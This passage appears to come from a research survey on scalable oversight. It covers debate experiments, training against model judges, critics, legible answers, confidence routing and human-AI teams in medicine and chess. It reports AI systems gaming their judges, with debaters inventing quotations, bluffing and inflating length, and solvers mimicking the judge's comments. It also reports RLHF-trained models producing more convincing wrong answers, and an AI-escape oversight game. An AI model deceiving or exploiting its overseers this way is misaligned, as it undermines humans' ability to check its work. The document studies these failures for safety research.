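Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

Each model had a general rating, taken from a public website where people compare chatbots, and separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in each of four games. A 400-point gap in general rating therefore does not necessarily mean a 400-point gap in a game. In one game, debate, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were its opponents. The other three were finding a hidden killer in the party game Mafia, spotting malicious code, and stopping an AI system from escaping in a role-play. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but not more successful debaters, which is encouraging for debate.

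Engels and colleagues also considered a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so three steps that each have an 80% chance of success have only a 51% chance of all succeeding. They estimated the chance of success across a 400-point gap in general rating, using the best number of steps for each game, at 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for the escape game.

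Debate's lead is misleading, because a judge that guesses at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates generally fall as the gap widens, and debate's levels off at about 50%, so at 400 points it is already close to chance. The researchers also extended the fitted lines beyond the data to reach 400, since the models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377.

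### Training against the judge

The debates described so far were between models that had not been trained to win them. A model that is rewarded by a judge during training can find and exploit the judge's weaknesses over many thousands of attempts, which researchers call reward hacking. An early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), reported that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories. Two studies from 2026 instead let the model produce its own solutions to mathematics problems.

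In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model, which is not updated during training, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers.

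Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy held up.

Alice's best accuracy was 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% when she trained on the answer key. By the measure that Burns and colleagues used, debate recovered 45% of the gap, or only about two percentage points. The stability matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and need a method that does not get worse if they train for too long.

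Bob exploited the judge too. In early runs he wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting him to between 50 and 150 words solved this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Telling him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions had no lasting effect, because he got more reward for attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotations and bluffed. Letting Alice reply helped the judge in that case, even though rebuttals had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments without training.

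Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment without restraining the critic. Their critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the last turn, when nobody could reply. The solutions still became more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that the set-ups explain some of the difference, because Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its problems at the start and they therefore limited how long it could reason. But both groups saw unrestrained critics exploit the judge, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think this is probably what happens by default.

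Solutions can therefore improve while the judge's verdicts on them get worse. Developers who only want a model that solves problems well might accept this, but someone who relies on the judge to accept or reject individual answers cannot. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows theoretically that even learning through debate can suffer disproportionately when the judge's feedback is unreliable.

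### Is a weak model like a layperson?

In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people improved after debates but several models did not, perhaps because a small model usually knows less than a large one and is also worse at following arguments. Gemma 7B gained nothing from debates even when they quoted an article it had not seen. A layperson can know little about nuclear fusion and still follow an argument about it, so a smaller model is a poor substitute for a person who lacks only knowledge.

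Capable models have the opposite problem, in that they often already know the answer. Even when Carro and colleagues told models what to believe, one responded to debates much as people did and another did not. An experiment with a single model can therefore mislead researchers about how well models replace people.

Debaters may also exploit different weaknesses in people than in models. People are unlikely to mistake a line in Alice's solution for their own verdict, though they might well favour a long, emphatic criticism. Word limits that protect one model from this may be too loose for a tired reviewer or needlessly strict for an attentive one. The judge and debaters in Elasky and colleagues' experiments also always came from the same family of models, so they may understand each other unusually well or overlook the same errors.

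A method that helps model judges is therefore worth testing with people, though one that fails with model judges might still work with people. Researchers can use models to compare many designs cheaply, then show people the debates from the most promising ones. Burns and colleagues proposed a similar check on their own method: have eight-year-olds, or people at about that level, supervise the strongest models and see whether the results resemble those from weak model supervisors.

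When the overseer is a model rather than a person, developers can test the same model that will serve as judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring beforehand, on a small set of answers known to be right or wrong, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. For mathematics and code, developers can build that set with an answer key or a test program. For a research plan, people would have to decide which answers were right, and they may face the same knowledge gap that led them to use a model as judge.

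## Experiments on tools that help people check

People can get help judging an AI system's output. A second model can point out mistakes, developers can train the first model to write answers that are easier to check, and a filter can send people only the cases the system is unsure about. People need this help most when training has made a model's mistakes harder to see.

### When training makes errors more convincing

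*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF, or training on human ratings, affected how well people could judge a model's answers on two tasks. On QuALITY, a set of story questions that several debate experiments also used, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five readers had three minutes with the story to decide which answer was right. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test inputs.

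The researchers tried two reward models for the stories. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about such stories, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to a website for comparing chatbots. For the programs, the researchers rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after RLHF |
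|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after RLHF, although the share that was correct barely changed. The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions cannot explain the increase. Lack of effort cannot explain it either, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

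Faulty programs from the original model usually failed the first test a student wrote. After RLHF, some passed all three to five of a student's tests. The programs were also harder to read, so students relied more on testing. On the story questions, the model's invented evidence became more plausible and its arguments more consistent. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing with the RLHF model, although it had almost perfectly recognised faulty code from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage programs.

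Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute how much these results show about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that the training code cut each story to its first 482 tokens (short pieces of text), although the average story had about 5,000. More than 85% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could only judge how convincing an argument sounded. Chandna and colleagues trained a newer model that reasoned step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the whole story. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

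Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and did not test people, so the corrected model might still mislead raters when it is wrong. The programming result may also hold up better. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but in a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. In a reply included there, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long texts is common in training, and that a reward model that doesn't see the story imitates raters who have no time to check it.

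The reply makes the experiment more relevant to oversight across a large knowledge gap, but it does not make the experiment good evidence of how often RLHF misleads raters who can check the answers. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for answers that were actually correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Critics that point out mistakes

A critic can also advise a person instead of a model judge. In an early experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries and showed some of them up to eight critiques from a model. When the writer of a summary had deliberately hidden a flaw, participants found it 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them.

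Participants with help could have found more flaws only because they accepted whatever the model wrote. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had the writers of the misleading summaries judge every criticism. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms valid when participants had help, compared with 73% when they did not, so the extra criticisms were about as reliable as the rest. But participants with help still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The models also seemed able to recognise some flawed answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them, which would leave a person without help on those flaws. The gap between recognising flaws and explaining them did not clearly shrink in larger models.

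*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, then rated several critiques of each altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT.

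For comparison, other contractors reviewed programs without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they did not know the software libraries the programs used.

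When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and occasionally added their own. These human-AI teams wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone, but they caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. A company that only wanted to catch as many bugs as possible therefore wouldn't have needed the contractors. The teams reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, though more than contractors alone. CriticGPT therefore helped the teams avoid false acceptances, and the contractors helped them avoid false rejections.

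CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. A second contractor who saw no critique rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and the contractors read its criticism before judging them.

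Critics that write more comments catch more real bugs but also invent more. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer and estimate the value of a comment that has probability *P* of being right as

*P* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *P*) × (cost of a false alarm).

A comment on code is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right, assuming that a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking the comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. If the bug would take 100 hours to fix, a 0.25% chance is enough. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let their reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Better information can reduce both kinds of error. When the researchers gave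 GPT-5 access to the whole codebase and let it run programs, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

### Answers written to be checked

Developers can also make the answer itself easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began by rewarding a model only for correct final answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

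To keep solutions readable, the researchers trained two models against each other, in a practical version of the interactive proofs from complexity theory. The game has three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones on problems with known answers.
2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that do.
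3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, and both models start again from their original state.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those the model had written before this training, and far more of them were right. However, the prover solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

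Training against a small model also helped people, which is encouraging because small models are often poor substitutes for human judges. But the game's success depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. It failed with a verifier ten times smaller than that and with one as large as the prover.

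The game also produces a model that is good at writing convincing errors. Contractors seemed to catch fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. The contractors could have solved the problems themselves with more time, so the experiment shows that clearer answers help people in a hurry, but not whether they help people who lack the knowledge to solve the problems.

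*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. One model solves the problem, and a second model, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The first model never has to trade accuracy for clarity. The translation must be faithful to the original, or the person will be checking an argument that the first model did not make. The paper reports better legibility without a loss of accuracy, but leaves proper measurement with human readers to future work.

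### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Even with critics and clearer answers, a person still has to look at everything. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested whether people could add more by judging only the cases where an AI system was unsure. The team, at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini had given users. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth.

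The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority, so it could range from 50% to 100%.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The human raters were 475 people from the online platform Prolific, who worked without the AI's help. They were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. An appendix instead gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI's score.

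Jain and colleagues then kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority otherwise. This sent 280 sentences to people. On those, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so the combination raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. If *s* is the share of cases that go to people, and *h* and *a* are the accuracy of people and of the AI on those cases, overall accuracy changes by

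*s*(*h* − *a*).

Here *s* is 14.6% and *h* − *a* is 10.8 points, which gives a gain of 1.6 points. People were worse than the AI overall but could still improve the result, because they were better on the cases they received.

The gain may be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, though a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. A more basic limit is that people never saw the mistakes the AI was confident about. By these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in the 1,638 sentences that people did not review. Even if people had reviewed the other 280 perfectly, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

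### Why evidence helped more than verdicts

The reviewers of the uncertain cases could also use the AI's research, even though its verdicts on those cases were worse than their own. To find out which parts of it were useful, Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and a tenth group nothing. Each group had about 72 members, and nobody took part in more than one. These are the results for individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences:

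| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but they lost most of that gain when it was wrong. Showing raters search results and quotations helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong, and it was the only one of the nine kinds of help that significantly raised accuracy on the whole set.

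A rater who sees only quotations has to judge for herself whether they support the sentence, while one who sees a verdict can just agree with it. The quotations are real passages from web pages, so they can point her to the right answer even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. An explanation that defends a wrong verdict is more likely to mislead her.

Warnings did not prevent overreliance. Raters who saw the AI's verdicts also saw notes that the verdicts could be wrong, and some saw a confidence score. But a score of 60% gives a rater reason to ignore the verdict only if she knows she is right more often than that, and people with little experience of a task rarely know how accurate they are. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw a verdict and a confidence score, without any evidence, did significantly worse than the unaided group. With a verdict alone, the drop was not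 quite statistically significant. Both results were close to the usual cut-off, so comparing them gives little evidence about whether the score itself made raters less accurate.

Paying raters for accuracy did not help either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes. The paper cites earlier research in which incentives did reduce overreliance.

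Another group saw two full sets of evidence and reasoning, one for and one against the sentence being accurate. This avoided overreliance, but raters were no more accurate than without help, even when the AI was right. The model had no training in arguing both sides, and raters had so much to read that many may have ignored the material. Other studies that Jain and colleagues cite also found that opposing explanations reduce overreliance but make people reject more good advice.

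### Practice and the fading benefit

Jain and colleagues next gave the search results and quotations to a larger group of 264 people and took a majority vote on each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that increase may be due to practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

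A later round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more than the raters in the table who had seen the evidence. Combining the AI with a majority vote of these experienced raters gave an accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the evidence, so the evidence no longer made a measurable difference.

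The likely reason is that experienced raters had learned to find and assess such evidence themselves. But the AI's verdicts on these sentences were no better than before and could still mislead them. Raters who saw the full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, were right 70.0% of the time, about four points less than those who worked alone. Some of the improvement between rounds may also have come from better raters returning more often, in which case individuals improved less than the averages did.

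An organisation that tests a tool on new reviewers may keep using it long after it has stopped helping them. To notice this, the organisation would have to let some reviewers occasionally work without the tool and compare accuracy with and without it on cases with known answers.

### When the AI's confidence misleads

Sending uncertain cases to people works only if the AI's confidence predicts its errors well. If the confidence scores in the Google DeepMind experiment had been unrelated to the AI's accuracy, the 280 sentences sent to people would have been a random sample. The AI would have been right on about 87.7% of them and the human majority on 80.6%, so using the human answers would have lowered overall accuracy to about 86.7%.

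If every confidence score were ten points too high, the developers could raise the threshold by ten points and send people the same cases. High scores on a particular kind of mistake are more dangerous. The score measures how often the AI's runs agree, so a model that has learned something false and repeats it in every run will get a high score, and nobody will review its verdict.

Developers could also have people check a random sample of the confident cases. But in this experiment, the human majority was wrong on about 18% of those sentences and the AI on about 8%. Most disagreements would have been human mistakes, so such a check would need specialists or much more time per sentence.

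Routing also fails if people are no better than the AI on questions where its confidence is low, since *s*(*h* − *a*) is then zero or negative. This is likely on harder material. Suppose a model has low confidence on 10% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and gets half of those right. Non-experts, who score 34% on GPQA, would lower its overall accuracy by 1.6 points if they took over these questions, while experts, who score 65%, would raise it by 1.5. This assumes the questions are no harder than average for people, which is probably too generous. If only non-experts are available, it would be better for the model to report its low confidence than to pass the question on.

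Researchers need trustworthy answers to find out whether people do better than AI on a given set of cases, and Jain and colleagues expect these answers to become harder to collect as AI improves. They argue that people will still have an advantage on questions about human values, because human preferences determine the right answer. An online commenter objected that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. A sufficiently capable AI system could also predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues replied that someone would still have to check the prediction, which would require asking people.

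## Trials of joint work with a stronger AI system

In most workplaces nobody sorts the cases beforehand, so a person sees the AI system's advice on every case and then makes the final decision. Researchers have tested this arrangement many times, usually by comparing the team with people working alone. For oversight, a more useful comparison is with whichever partner does better alone. If the team beats both partners, this is called complementarity. If it does worse than the AI alone, the person's involvement has lowered accuracy.

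*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the tasks were scored differently, each result was converted to Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

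That average combines two opposite results. The team beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so these results apply to an overseer who reviews advice from a system that knows more than she does.

Explaining the AI's advice and showing how confident it was are popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference. The type of task mattered more. Teams did worse than the better partner working alone when they chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They did slightly better when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19), but this figure is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

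### What the weaker partner has to know

One experiment in the collection used the same design and the same AI accuracy for several tasks. Two of them show the contrast clearly:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A weaker partner who ignores the AI in randomly chosen cases lowers the team's accuracy. In each hotel review she decides herself, her 55% chance of being right replaces the AI's 73% chance. If she does this in 22% of reviews, the team's accuracy is 73 − 0.22 × 18, or 69%, which is about what the participants achieved.

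The participants did have something to contribute. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have been right about 55% of the reviews that the AI got wrong. Those cases would make up 15% of all reviews, and a team that always followed whichever partner was right would have scored 88%. But the participants would also have been wrong about 33% of all reviews while the AI was right, so when the two disagreed, the person would have been right only 31% of the time.

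A weaker partner can therefore raise accuracy without knowing more than the AI overall, but only if she can tell when to trust her own answer over the AI's. When a question has two possible answers, overriding the AI helps only if more than half of the answers she overrides are wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to rely on the AI, which would explain the results for birds. This is a hypothesis, because the experiment did not vary people's skill at the same task.

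An overseer improves on the AI's accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces by rejecting right answers, and this becomes harder as the AI improves. If the AI makes one error in 1,000 two-option questions and she has an even chance of catching it, she must reject fewer than about one right answer in 2,000.

### The same comparison with generative AI

Most of these experiments used older systems, such as image classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the figures, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers by 26 October 2026. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (−0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

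Only 171 of those results, from 54 experiments, came with a score for the AI alone. Most published experiments on working with generative AI therefore can't show whether the person improved on the AI's own performance. The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the two confidence intervals overlap and the tasks differ, so this is weak evidence that teams are getting worse. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20.

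An automated review can also make mistakes. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30. They say their own checks were too small to test reliability formally.

Teams did comparatively well when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had divided the work in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. In the update, the association between dividing the work and better performance is statistically significant, but the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Dividing the work, like routing cases by confidence, lets a weaker partner contribute where she is stronger. But the AI's share goes unchecked unless someone reviews it separately.

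### Doctors with a language model

In a randomised trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

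The comparison favours the model somewhat. The researchers wrote its instructions carefully, while the doctors received no training in how to use it. The scoring also gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which suits a model that writes at length. Still, the doctors gained little from access to a much better adviser.

In a second trial by the same group, published in 2025, 92 doctors described how they would manage patients' care, such as which treatment or test to choose next. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. Their scores were close to those of GPT-4 alone, so on this task doctors could use the model's knowledge but did not measurably add to it.

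In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong advice from an AI model affects doctors' diagnoses. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors on three. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with correct advice, it scored about 62% on the other three.

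The training evidently did not protect the doctors from wrong advice. But the trial had no group that worked without advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors who received wrong advice did worse than they would have alone.

### Doctors overseeing an AI system's consultations

In these trials the doctor saw the case and the advice together. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested an arrangement closer to supervision in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They adapted AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations, to question a patient by text without giving personal medical advice. It then writes a note with its proposed diagnoses and treatment plan, and drafts a message to the patient. An experienced doctor reads the conversation and the note, edits the note and the message where necessary, and decides whether to send the message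 or follow up with the patient directly.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. Twenty supervising doctors with a median of 12 years' experience reviewed the notes without knowing whether a person or the AI system had written them. Other doctors then judged the results.

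After the supervisors' review, AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career doctors. The supervisors approved its message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Supervision took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

The supervisors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. Their edits improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 20% of scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in about 17%. The supervisors helped weaker colleagues more than they helped the stronger system, which resembles the pattern in the meta-analysis. Part of the difference is due to AMIE's notes leaving less room for improvement.

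The independent doctors judged the supervisor's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's scenarios. In most of the others, they thought the supervisor had not edited AMIE's notes properly. AMIE covered only 64.2% of the warning signs that the interviewer was supposed to ask about, though this was more than either human group did. A supervisor who reads the conversation afterwards has to notice the questions AMIE never asked, which is harder than correcting a mistake in the text.

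Better training might help, since Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* notes that clinicians have not learned to work in this way. The human interviewers had not learned to either, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what these interviewers can do. The result shows how experienced doctors perform when they first supervise such a system with an unfamiliar tool, and they may well improve.

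### A larger gap on difficult cases

Unlike AMIE, Microsoft's MAI-DxO system also decides which tests to order. In a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, it received simulated cases one piece at a time, asked for more information and revised its diagnosis as the answers came in. It found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). General physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

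The study compared the system with individual generalists, although a hospital would usually bring in specialists for cases this hard. It also did not test doctors and the system together. If their errors were independent, the system would be wrong and a doctor with 36% accuracy would be right in about 6% of all cases. Even a doctor who always knew when to overrule the system would then raise accuracy only from 83% to about 89%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for doctors too.

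Simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work. A real patient may describe a symptom vaguely, forget a medicine or refuse a test, and a doctor can notice that someone looks ill before asking anything. The journal's cases were also all eventually diagnosed, whereas many real patients recover or go home without a diagnosis. Nobody was treated based on the answers, so the study could not measure whether patients would have lived longer or had fewer complications.

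Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an earlier study in *Science*, in which an OpenAI reasoning model made diagnoses from the records of patients already treated in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points between triage and admission, the model matched and often outperformed doctors. Using real records avoids the need for invented patients, but the model still works from what the staff chose to write down. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital, where researchers will examine how well it decides which patients in the waiting room need care most urgently, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

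### Teaching people what the system knows

An overseer might do better if she could learn from the system. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It had never studied human games, so it could have discovered ideas that people had missed. Chess suits this test because strong programs can check moves far more easily than anyone can check a new idea in medicine.

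AlphaZero does not describe its ideas in words. When it evaluates a position, its neural network produces a long list of numbers, and Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that might represent a concept:

1. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then searched for patterns that set the program's preferred sequence of moves apart from worse ones.
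2. They trained another network, which did not know the concept, on example positions. They kept the concept only if this helped the network choose the right moves in new positions.
3. They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games, and kept only patterns that AlphaZero's games explained better. This removed another 27% of the concepts.

Four grandmasters, three of them with ratings above 2700, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

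| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 points |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to attack a knight, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the same square. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens the opponent's king, which makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. After seeing the explanation, the grandmaster called the idea clever. The grandmaster had found AlphaZero's plan in none of the first set of puzzles on this concept, but found it in two of the four new ones.

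All four players improved, but the smallest gain was one puzzle. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first. The players may also have learned more generally to look for surprising moves. Overall, they still missed more than half of the final puzzles. They sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, perhaps out of habit.

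The study measured how often the players agreed with AlphaZero, not whether they could recognise its mistakes. Someone who learns a system's ideas may become better at explaining its good decisions but also more willing to accept its bad ones. Researchers could test this by including positions in which the program's move is wrong. Most overseers also face a much larger gap between their knowledge and the system's than these players did, who were four of the best in the world and could work out an idea from a few examples. A doctor with an average knowledge of genetics may not be able to do that with a system's ideas about a rare disease.

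### Losing skill through reliance

Working with a capable system may also widen the knowledge gap between people and the system, if people stop practising the skills they need to check it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, most early in their careers, complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assistant did not make programmers significantly faster at the tasks.

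The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that matters most for oversight. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the explanation group may have done better because more motivated people asked for more explanations. The study was also small, covered a single library and tested people right after the task. It measured how well people acquired a new skill, so it can't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

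A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered colonoscopies at four medical centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to mark suspected growths on the screen. Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without the AI. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop could mean they had come to depend on the markings within a few months.

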